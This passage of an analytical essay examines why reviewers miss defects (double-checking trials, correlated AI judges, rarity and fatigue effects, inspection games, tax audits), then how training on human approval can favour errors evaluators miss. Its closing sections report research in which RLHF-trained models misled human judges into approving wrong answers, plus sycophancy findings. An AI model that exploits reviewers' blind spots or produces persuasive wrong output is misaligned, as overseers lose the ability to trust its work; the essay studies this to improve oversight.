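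In 2022, Cymek and Manzey found a similar effect between people. Participants checked the quality of chemical products after a partner had checked it. When participants saw that the partner made almost no mistakes, they checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check themselves.

Medicine provides some of the best evidence that a second checker can help. Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, ran a randomized trial in which 82 nurses prepared medicines in simulations with planted errors. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, while pairs in which each nurse made a separate check found 77.7%. That gain is about half of what it would have been if the two nurses' misses were independent. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on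 the effect of a double check*, also found that a double check raised detection in a simulation, though many errors still went unnoticed.

In the 2026 trial, pairing raised the detection rate for experienced nurses but not for less experienced ones. Experienced nurses found 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs, close to the 86% expected if the two checkers missed errors independently. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They also showed more signs of loafing, since they found considerably more errors alone than as the first of two checkers.

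Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks. She cites her team's observations of more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital, where only 1% of double checks were truly independent and double-checking was not associated with fewer errors. In most of the other checks, the nurses shared information as they checked. This is strong evidence against the usual practice but weaker evidence against independent checks, which were rare. But nurses said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

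*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine studies of two-person checks outside healthcare, in aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology laboratories. None found that two people detected more errors than one. Nine studies, most of only fair quality, can't rule out a benefit, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a second reviewer halves the number of missed defects.

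In a rail-control simulation with 198 participants, pairs identified misrouted trains more accurately when they checked independently than when they collaborated (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025, *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*). A review of nursing practice, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, recommends that the second nurse compare the medicine with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. In code review, the equivalent would be to hide the first reviewer's comments until the second has finished, and to record each person's findings separately.

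### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

AI reviewers cost little to add, and each can be run without being told that another has checked the work, but they may still miss the same defects. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. A judgment counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. In one set of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong on 51, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

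Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. At the measured correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this equivalent number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. In another data set, the best model was right on 84.2% of the items, compared with 77.7% for the majority vote.

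People often disagree about items like these, so some of the errors the models share may be defensible interpretations. This is less likely when a test can confirm that a defect is real.

Better models' mistakes aren't necessarily more independent of each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company.

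This correlation is similar to the one in the running example, where the reviewer's blind spot for a quarter of the defects produces a correlation of 0.5 between repeated misses. The corresponding figure for two code checkers in the railway experiment is about 0.26, but the tasks differ too much to compare people and AI directly.

Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the leading models and weaker open ones. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok. As with the railway checks, a different reviewer, human or AI, is useful only if it is also good enough at finding faults.

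### Pooling the findings of different AI reviewers

When defects are hard to see, there is reason to consider every AI reviewer's findings instead of taking a majority vote, as with human inspectors. Even a few differences between AI reviewers can then be valuable.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering the text and some by deleting information, and had general-purpose models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93.

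Running the same model three times did not uncover additional errors, although Litvak did not experiment much with settings that make a model's answers vary more. Adding different systems uncovered far more. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, caught only 57 errors but had the most catches that no other system made. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with $0.30 for GPT-5.5. A $50 second opinion is easier to justify when a missed error would cost thousands of dollars than when the document is minor.

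Litvak describes the models as surprisingly uncorrelated, which seems to contradict the findings on AI judges. Part of the explanation is that he counted an error as caught if any system reported it, whereas Kohli, like Hossain and colleagues, mostly studied votes. The systems were also far from independent. If each had missed errors independently at its own miss rate, practically none of the 100 errors would have escaped all of them, but seven did.

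All seven were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about whether the authors had reported every measure, and no system flagged their absence. Another model that reads the paper in the same way would probably miss it too. A checklist of statements that every paper must contain might work better, because it prompts the reviewer to check for statements that may be missing.

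These results depend on another AI model, which decided whether a system's comments matched the planted errors. Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, so a pool of systems might miss more or less than 7% of natural errors.

Litvak also did not measure false alarms. The original papers had flaws he had not assessed, so a comment that matched no planted error could still be correct. The systems in his main comparison made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, including many likely duplicates, while GPT-5.5 alone made 512 in its best run. A few well-chosen systems would catch most of the additional errors with fewer comments, but someone would still have to check which comments were correct.

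## How workload, rarity and scheduling change the miss rate

So far we have assumed that the detection probability, d, varies from defect to defect but not with the reviewer's working conditions. In practice, the same person misses more when defects are rare, when she has already done many reviews that day, and when she splits her time into checks that are too short. A company that measures d under one workload can't assume d will be the same under another.

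### When defects are rare

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothing, birds and food. The experimenters warned them that tools would be rare and told them to resist answering "no" automatically. Among the ten who had only one chance to answer, the miss rate still rose from 10% when half of the pictures contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. In 1,000 pictures, the number of tools would fall from 500 to 20, but the number missed would fall only from 50 to about 6.

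Harris reported in 1968 that factory inspectors became less accurate as defects became rarer. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes a "fault rate effect", in which inspectors detect defects less well with each successive reinspection.

The miss rate depends on how often each type of defect occurs, as well as on the overall defect rate. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 rarest, each of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognizing the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. In the running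 example, 2% of changes are defective, but a missing permission check might occur in only one change in 2,000. The reviewer's average d of 0.6 could be far too high for that defect.

### Seeing a defect and being willing to flag it

A reviewer can miss more defects because she has become worse at telling defective work from sound work, or because she now wants stronger evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, that defective items tend to give more of it than sound ones, and that she flags an item when her suspicion passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe her performance:

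d′ = z(d) − z(a)

c = −[z(d) + z(a)] / 2

Here a is the false alarm rate, and z converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal distribution. Sensitivity, d′ (a different quantity from d), is the difference between the average suspicion that defective items arouse and the average that sound items arouse. The criterion, c, is the position of the reviewer's threshold for flagging an item, and a higher value means that she flags fewer items. The reviewer in the running example, with d at 0.6 and a at 3%, has a sensitivity of 2.1 and a criterion of 0.8.

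Applying these formulas to the average error rates that Fleck and Mitroff report gives the following:

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | Other pictures flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Sensitivity stayed the same while the criterion more than doubled. Each row depends on only four to seven false alarms, so the close agreement in sensitivity is partly luck, but the pattern is typical. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The analysis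 also left out more than half of the qualifying comparisons for lack of data.

A company can use this to diagnose a fall in d. Suppose the reviewer's d drops from 0.6 to 0.4. If she has only become less willing to flag, her false alarm rate should also fall, from 3% to just under 1%. If it stays at 3%, her sensitivity has fallen, perhaps because the agent's defects have become harder to see. Urging her to flag more would then mostly produce more false alarms.

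The criterion is only a summary, however, and several kinds of behavior can raise it. Someone who stops searching early flags fewer items of every kind and so appears more cautious. In an eye-tracking experiment (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*), people missed 32% of rare targets under ordinary conditions. In a little over half of those misses they never looked at the target, and in the rest they looked at it but still answered that there was none. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

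### Why a good reviewer flags less when defects are rarer

Flagging less isn't necessarily a mistake. If few changes are defective, a given level of suspicion is more likely to be a false alarm. With E as the cost of an escape and F as the cost of a false alarm, the cheapest criterion is

c = ln[ (1 − p)F / (p E) ] / d′

The next table applies this to a reviewer whose sensitivity is always 2.1, with E at $2,000 and F at $100 as before.

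| Defect rate | Defects found | Sound changes flagged | Escapes per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 24% | 7.5 |
| 2% | 74% | 6.9% | 5.2 |
| 1% | 62% | 3.5% | 3.8 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 1.6% | 2.5 |

The defect rate falls 20-fold from the top row to the bottom, but escapes fall only threefold, even though the reviewer is equally able in every row and makes the best decision each time. This also partly explains the fault rate effect. If one reviewer removes 12 of the 20 defects, the defect rate for the second reviewer is 0.8%. If she is equally able and adjusts her criterion correctly, she will find 58% of the remaining defects instead of 74%, before accounting for any kinds of defects that both reviewers tend to miss.

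The reviewer in the running example flags too little at these costs. Her criterion suits a defect rate of about 0.9%, but the actual rate is 2%. If she flagged more readily, she would find 74% of the defects instead of 60%. Even with the extra false alarms, the gain from full review would rise from about $1,060 a month to $2,940. A company might get this improvement by telling her the true defect rate and what an escaped defect costs, though Fleck and Mitroff's warnings did not prevent the effect.

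Inspectors probably differ in how much they adjust. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* (1995) proposes a measure called lability, which is 0 for an inspector whose error rates stay constant and 1 for one who adjusts fully, as signal detection theory predicts. The calculations in earlier sections assume a lability of 0.

### Feedback can make the shift larger

Feedback after every item may make reviewers more reluctant to flag defects. Caruso and colleagues found that it was associated with a criterion shift nearly one standard deviation larger than with no feedback. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so a company that shows its reviewers a "no problems reported" message after each approval may be training them to approve.

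In some tasks, rarity makes people without feedback flag more. Levari and colleagues found that as one category became rarer in a sorting task, people began to include items in it that they would earlier have left out. A code reviewer who rarely learns whether her approvals were right might similarly start objecting to trivial matters once serious defects become scarce. In the search tasks that Caruso and colleagues discuss, withholding feedback reduced or removed the reluctance to flag, but did not reliably make people flag more than usual.

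It is uncertain how much of this applies to 20-minute reviews, because most of the experiments used simple pictures and answers within seconds. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and cite a large study in which rarity had no significant effect on their accuracy. Other studies did find that rarity affected the accuracy of trained radiologists and airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Hasty answers are probably less of a problem in code review, but reviewers can still come to expect that the next change will be sound, even on a longer task.

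### Later in the working day

People who watch for occasional signals in monotonous tasks tend to detect a smaller share of them as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Early work by Colquhoun and Baddeley, cited by Caruso and colleagues, found that the frequency of signals in such tasks affects only the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before reporting a signal. Embrey's 1976 thesis applied these ideas to industry and included a study of people inspecting photographs of nuclear particles, with time on task as one of the variables.

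The best field evidence comes from *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017), which analyzed thousands of food-safety inspections of restaurants by local health departments. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day, and 5.07% fewer when an inspection risked keeping them at work past their usual finishing time. Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors left cleaner establishments until later, and concluded that this did not explain the decline.

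The effects are small for a single inspection but can add up. The fourth inspection of the day would produce about 9% fewer citations than the first, or 14% fewer if it was also at risk of running late. If all the lost citations were real violations, an inspector who started the day with a d of 0.6 would have a d of about 0.52 in the 14% case.

Inspectors also cited 1.51% more violations at an establishment for each additional violation they had cited at the previous one, so five extra violations would raise the next count by about 8%. The two establishments were unrelated, so the first visit had presumably changed the inspector's expectations or mood. This resembles the low-prevalence effect, since inspectors who have recently found problems report more of them. A worsening record at the previous establishment also led to more citations at the next, but an improving record did not lead to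 a matching decrease.

Nobody reinspected the restaurants to count their actual violations, so the data can't show whether tired inspectors overlooked violations or saw them and chose not to record them. Some of the missing citations may even have been unjustified. Ibanez and Toffel treat the decline as lost stringency, which is plausible because recording a violation takes more effort than letting it go.

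The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), measures the day's work by time spent inspecting and reaches the same conclusion. Its online supplement lists 5,328 inspections that were an inspector's first of the day and 3,618 that were the second, so the decline does not depend on a few unusually long days.

People who supervise AI agents may face a similar problem when the agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. A restaurant inspector makes a handful of visits a day, but an agent can ask for that many approvals in a few minutes.

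### How many reviews to do in a day

If d falls as the number of daily reviews rises, a reviewer can find fewer defects by doing more reviews. Suppose that at r reviews a day

d = 0.8 − 0.01r

These numbers are invented, but they make the trade-off easy to see. The number of defects found is proportional to r d.

| Reviews per day | Detection probability | Relative number of defects found |
|---|---|---|
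| 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 16 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 12 |

At a defect rate of 2%, the reviewer would find about one defect every three days at 40 reviews a day, and one every four days at either 20 or 60. A manager who counts completed reviews would think the reviewer doing 60 was three times as productive as the one doing 20, even though both let through the same number of defects.

The best number of reviews per day also depends on how the company pays for them. If the reviewer's salary is fixed and she has nothing else to do, 40 reviews a day finds the most defects. If each review costs $20 and each defect that escapes costs $2,000, reviews beyond the fifteenth each day cost more than they save.

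*The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* reports seven studies in which the relationship between speed and accuracy was similar whatever the product, and gives a method for finding the most economical speed. Shorter reviews alone are not enough to make the total number of defects found fall. Under the exponential search law, a reviewer with 400 minutes who finds 60% of defects in 20 minutes would find 37% in 10 minutes and 26% in just under 7. Her relative total would rise from 12 at 20 reviews to 14.7 at 40 and 15.8 at 60. For the total to fall, another factor would have to reduce what she finds as the pace increases, such as fatigue or several minutes of preparation before each review.

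### Dividing a fixed number of hours

Preparation time also limits how often it makes sense to inspect the same system. Suppose the reviewer has 60 minutes a month for one part of the software. Each check needs 5 minutes of set-up, in which she opens the files and recalls how they work, and she then takes an average of 20 minutes of searching to find a defect that is there. If she makes n checks, she has 60 − 5n minutes left for searching. The probability that she finds a defect that was present from the start is

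1 − exp[ −(60 − 5n)/20 ]

For defects that appear during the month, the table gives the mean time to detection from the earlier formula, T(1/d − 1/2), assuming she repeats the same schedule every month.

| Checks per month | Searching per check | Chance of detection in each check | Found within the month, if present from the start | Mean time to detection of a new defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 minutes | 94% | 94% | 17 days |
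| 2 | 25 minutes | 71% | 92% | 13.5 days |
| 4 | 10 minutes | 39% | 86% | 15 days |
| 8 | 2.5 minutes | 12% | 63% | 30 days |

Every extra check takes 5 minutes away from searching, so with more checks the reviewer always finds fewer of the defects that were there from the start, but she finds some of them earlier. With four checks, she has found 39% of those defects after about a week and 63% by the middle of the month, whereas a single check at the end of the month finds nothing until then. Up to a point, more checks also find new defects sooner. Eight checks are worse than one on both measures because she spends 40 of her 60 minutes on set-up.

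The best number of checks per month depends on how long a defect takes to cause harm. If a defect causes a failure exactly one month after it appears, one check a month is best and catches 94% of defects in time. If the delay is half a month, one check catches 47%, two catch 71% and four catch 63%. If the delay is a quarter of a month, four checks catch 39%, compared with 23% for one. In this example, spacing checks about one delay apart works reasonably well, provided that leaves enough time for searching.

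If set-up took one minute instead of five, a reviewer making eight checks would find 93% of the defects present from the start, and would find new ones after less than 12 days on average. A company that wants frequent checks might therefore gain more from a tool that shows the reviewer what has changed since her last check than from additional hours.

These figures are based on the assumption that she searches as well in the 55th minute as in the first and has no blind spots. If she tires during a long check, splitting it up is more attractive than it appears in the table.

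The same question arises when an inspector divides time among different items. Lee and Hong (2011), in *A Sampling Inspection Plan with Human Error*, had 15 students search a screen of symbols for the letter A, 30 times each. They fitted the exponential law to the results, with a mean search time of about 30 seconds, and calculated how many items an inspector would need to sample to tell lots with 1% defects from lots with 10%. A perfect inspector would need 40 items, one who looks at each item for 50 seconds would need 50, and one who looks for only 5 seconds would need 250. If handling takes no time, the 5-second looks are faster overall, taking 21 minutes in total compared with 42 for the 50-second looks. Adding 10 seconds to pick up and put down each item raises the totals to about 63 and 50 minutes, which makes the longer looks faster.

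### What reduces the miss rate

Many obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one attempt raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues note that showing people which parts of a picture they had not looked at did not make them search more thoroughly, and that filming them improved detection in general but did not change the effect of rarity.

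Smaller batches have not helped either, at least within a single search. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) divided each search into two smaller ones, separated in space or time, and rare targets remained as hard to find. Dividing up a long working day may still help, since the experiment tested the effect of rarity, not fatigue.

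The largest improvement came from letting people correct their answers. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of pictures contained a tool, corrections cut this group's miss rate from 27% to 10%. Nearly all the corrections were of misses, where people noticed the tool just after answering "no". But in 2009, Van Wert and colleagues reported that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves. A code reviewer is less likely to approve a change by reflex than these participants were to answer by reflex, but a company could still wait ten minutes after each approval before merging the change, so that the reviewer can withdraw her approval if she has second thoughts.

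Changing the question can also help. Taylor and colleagues asked people which item in a picture most resembled the target, instead of whether the target was there, and people no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. But with this question, people pick an item in every picture, including those without a target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva had people then decide whether the item they picked was really a target, the effect of rarity returned. In code review, it might still be useful to ask which part of a change is most likely to be wrong, because a second person or a test can then check that part.

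The remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues was to raise the defect rate artificially, with bursts of pictures in which targets were common and feedback followed each answer. Airports similarly project false images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Becker and colleagues tested how well such seeded targets help people find real ones. In the eye-tracking experiment, 32 people searched 150 real pictures, with or without another 50 that contained known targets. The extra pictures raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant change in false alarms.

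The benefit was limited to the kinds of target that the experimenters seeded. In another experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. When all the seeded targets were of one kind, detection of that kind improved the most and detection of the other did not improve. A company that seeds its reviewers' work with off-by-one errors should therefore not expect them to find more missing permission checks. They could even find fewer if they start to look mainly for off-by-one errors, although the experiment found no significant harm.

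Seeding is also expensive when reviews are long. At the experiment's ratio of one seeded picture to three real ones, the reviewer in the running example would have to read 333 more changes a month, which would cost about $6,700. With a similar gain in d, the reviewer would catch about 1.5 more defects, worth $3,000. Fewer seeds might be enough when real defects are as rare as 2%, and the seeds could also help the company estimate d. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

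Incentives may also weaken the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that rewards do, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports the same for motivation and for misleading feedback. But misleading feedback can make people flag too much, as exaggerated reports of misses did in a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe. A company that lies to its reviewers about their misses also risks losing their trust.

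The usual advice for reducing fatigue is to give people breaks and rotate them between tasks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation for people who oversee AI agents, but their position paper does not measure the benefit. Ibanez and Toffel cite a study in which judges denied parole more often as the day went on, with some recovery after a meal. This is weak support for giving inspectors breaks, because the study covered only eight judges and denying parole is not much like missing a defect.

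*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* estimates that restaurant inspectors would detect 11% more violations if managers removed the effects of the working day and doubled the effect of bad results at the previous establishment. That is probably an upper limit, since no schedule can make every inspection the first of the day. If the same 11% gain applied to the reviewer in the running example, her d would rise from 0.6 to about 0.67, and she would find roughly one more defect a month. Even without reaching that limit, she could read the riskiest changes first each morning and leave the routine ones for the afternoon, which would take no extra time.

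## When the producer adapts to what inspectors miss

The calculations so far assume that the agent makes the same mistakes whether or not the reviewer can see them. But people who gain from breaking a rule may adapt to what an inspector misses. Even if an AI system doesn't fear penalties as people do, training it on human approval can also favor errors that people don't notice.

### The deterrence condition

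In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying a rule they would gain from breaking. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to areas such as accounting and environmental monitoring.

Suppose a contractor runs the AI agent for the company and has promised to test every change before he submits it. Skipping the tests saves him g per change. The company reviews a random share f of the changes, and if the reviewer examines an untested one, she notices with probability d. He then loses S, which includes the g he had saved. Skipping the tests doesn't pay if

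f d S ≥ g

If S is ten times g, the product f d must be at least 0.1. The company then has to review one change in six if d is 0.6, and half of them if d is 0.2. If d is below 0.1, even reviewing every change does not deter the producer. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state considering whether to break an arms control treaty.

False alarms weaken deterrence because the contractor may also pay a penalty when he has done the tests. If the penalty is the same for a false accusation as for a correct one, the condition becomes f (d − a) S ≥ g. A reviewer who notices 20% of untested changes but also objects to 10% of tested ones would have to review every change, whereas half would be enough without the false alarms.

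If the contractor can choose how to break the rule, the d in these formulas is the reviewer's chance of catching the violation she is least likely to detect, not her average. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a model by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir in which the violator picks the violation that the inspector is least likely to detect, and the inspector picks the test that does best against that choice for a given false alarm rate. A reviewer whose average d is 0.6, but who never notices a quarter of the possible violations, therefore fails to deter anyone who knows which ones she misses.

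### When both sides randomize

If the contractor always tested his changes, the reviews would find nothing and the company would be tempted to stop them. He would then have no reason to test. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium both randomize. With r as the cost of a review and E as the cost of an untested change that gets through, the company reviews a share f of changes and the contractor skips the tests on a share p, where

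f = g / (d S)

p = r / (d E)

At this f, the contractor gains nothing on average by skipping the tests. At this p, a review is worth exactly what it costs, so p is the break-even defect rate calculated earlier for the case without false alarms. Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version differs slightly because their inspector also collects the fine.

The table uses a g of $100, an S of $1,000, an r of $20 and an E of $2,000.

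| Detection probability | Changes reviewed | Changes left untested | Untested changes that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 1.7% | 15 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 5% | 45 |
| 0.12 | 83% | 8.3% | 75 |
| 0.08 | 100% | 100% | 920 |

As d falls, the company reviews more, but the contractor also skips more tests. In the first four rows, the reviewer catches only a tenth of the untested changes. Once d drops below 0.1, review no longer deters the contractor, and he stops testing altogether. When the number of defects doesn't depend on the reviewer, a slightly lower d always lets through only slightly more defects.

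In this model, a larger penalty doesn't reduce violations. If the penalty S doubles, the company reviews half as often and the contractor skips as many tests as before. Tsebelis made this argument about crime, according to Kolokoltsov and colleagues. The argument assumes that the inspector inspects less often when violations become less worthwhile, which a company with a fixed review policy might not do.

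Avenhaus compared a similar model with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In the model, a check always catches a passenger without a ticket, and the recommended share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine. This roughly matched the actual figures. The model also predicts that fines will just cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half that cost. Avenhaus suggests this is partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognize the inspectors before a check, which would make the real d lower than 1.

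The company can do much better by committing in advance to a review rate, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In the equilibrium with d at 0.6, reviews and untested changes together cost the company about $33 per change. If it credibly promised to review slightly more than one change in six, the contractor would always test, and the reviews would cost about $3.40 per change. The reviewer would then never find an untested change, so a manager who applied the break-even formula to the reviewer's record would mistakenly cancel the reviews, and the contractor would start skipping tests again.

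Timing also matters if the violator keeps gaining until the violation is detected. In another of Avenhaus's models, an inspector visits a facility at the end of each year and always detects a violation, but also makes one earlier visit that may miss it. If false alarms are ignored, the best time for the earlier visit is d/(1 + d) of the way through the year. If that visit always detects a violation (d = 1), it should come after six months, and a violation lasts six months on average before detection. If d is 0.6, it should come after 4.5 months, and a violation lasts 7.5 months on average. A less reliable visit does less to shorten violations that begin early in the year, so it should come sooner.

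### What tax audits miss

Tax audits provide evidence of how much inspectors can miss when people have reason to hide violations. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) examined random audits of more than 100,000 US taxpayers for 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people in most income groups had failed to report 4% to 5% of their income, but found only 0.6% unreported among the top 0.01%.

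Guyton and colleagues argue that the auditors were missing evasion at the top of the income distribution. They studied people who disclosed hidden foreign accounts through a government program. In earlier random audits, auditors had checked whether 98 of these people were reporting such accounts properly, and had flagged fewer than five. This puts d at about 4% or less, so even if every evader were audited, the penalty would have to be at least 25 times the gain to deter such evasion.

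That figure could be too low, since anyone an audit had already caught would have had no undeclared account left to disclose. But random audits of the whole population also found far fewer undeclared accounts than people later disclosed. The Internal Revenue Service's other audits, which target suspicious returns, covered about 17% of the top 0.01% each year. They found unpaid tax equal to at least 1.2% of what the whole group owed, while the random audits put the group's total evasion at less than 0.05%.

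Auditors also had trouble with private businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. In the random audits of individuals, they rarely examined the businesses' own tax returns. When the tax agency directly audited a random sample of one common type of business, it found about 20% of net income was unreported.

Guyton and colleagues suggest that rich taxpayers pay to make detection less likely. Suppose someone can evade $100,000 in tax and would lose $1 million if an audit caught him. For $50,000, he can lower d, the chance that an audit detects the evasion, from 0.6 to 0.05. He does better to evade openly if the tax agency audits fewer than about 9% of people like him, and to pay for concealment if it audits more. Auditing one person in six would be enough to deter open evasion, but with concealment he still expects to gain about $42,000. More audits can therefore lower d by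 making concealment worth buying.

The data don't prove that people moved their money abroad because audits were weak, but people do respond to the risk of detection. Earlier work cited by Guyton and colleagues found that a crackdown in 2008 and 2009 caused a large increase in the reporting of foreign accounts. The data also reflect only the audit procedures of the time, and banks and other third parties began reporting foreign accounts to the US government in 2014.

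### How training can change what reviewers miss

The contractor and the taxpayer weigh a gain against a penalty, but a producer can adapt without doing so. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' evolutionary version of the inspection game, people copy behavior that seems to have worked for others, and violations spread when violators do better. Training an AI system on approval similarly makes approved kinds of output more common.

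Suppose the agent's 20 defects a month are split evenly between two kinds, and the reviewer finds 90% of one kind and 30% of the other. Its developer then trains it to imitate only the changes she approved. Ignoring false alarms, the next 1,000 changes would contain about one defect of the first kind and seven of the second. Her average d falls from 0.6 to under 0.4, although her skill hasn't changed. But only about five defects escape instead of eight, because the agent makes fewer of both kinds.

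So a falling d doesn't by itself mean that training has made things worse. In this simple model, a kind of defect becomes more common relative to sound work only if reviewers flag it less often than they flag sound work, that is, if its d is below a. This could happen if, for example, a wrong answer sounds more confident than a correct one.

### The 2024 experiment on human evaluators

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affected people's ability to spot wrong answers. They trained small language models, now long out of date, to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. Thirty-five people judged the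 answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
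| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the share of outputs that human judges approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but barely changed how many were correct. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often.

If the reviewer in the running example had a similar drop in d, from 0.6 to 0.4, and the agent's defect rate stayed the same, she would find 8 defects a month instead of 12. That would look like an improvement in her records, but the number of escaped defects would rise from 8 to 12.

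Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this experiment. The training software had cut the texts so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the texts, so they could reward persuasive answers but had little basis for identifying correct ones. When they reran one of the two question-answering setups with the full texts and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

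Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the programming task, where the cuts were less severe. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They published their critique with a reply from the original team, which defended the setup as realistic because people with limited time can't check long texts either.

The rerun is good evidence that training on approval can make a model more accurate when the model has the information it needs and the reward can detect errors. The original result is more relevant to work that reviewers can't check properly, where d may be close to a. Even there, its figures probably exaggerate the effect.

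### Later evidence

Other studies support the broader concern that responses can win approval without being accurate. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased all four kinds of misleading language it measured, including unverified claims. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which preference data makes a model agree with its users more.

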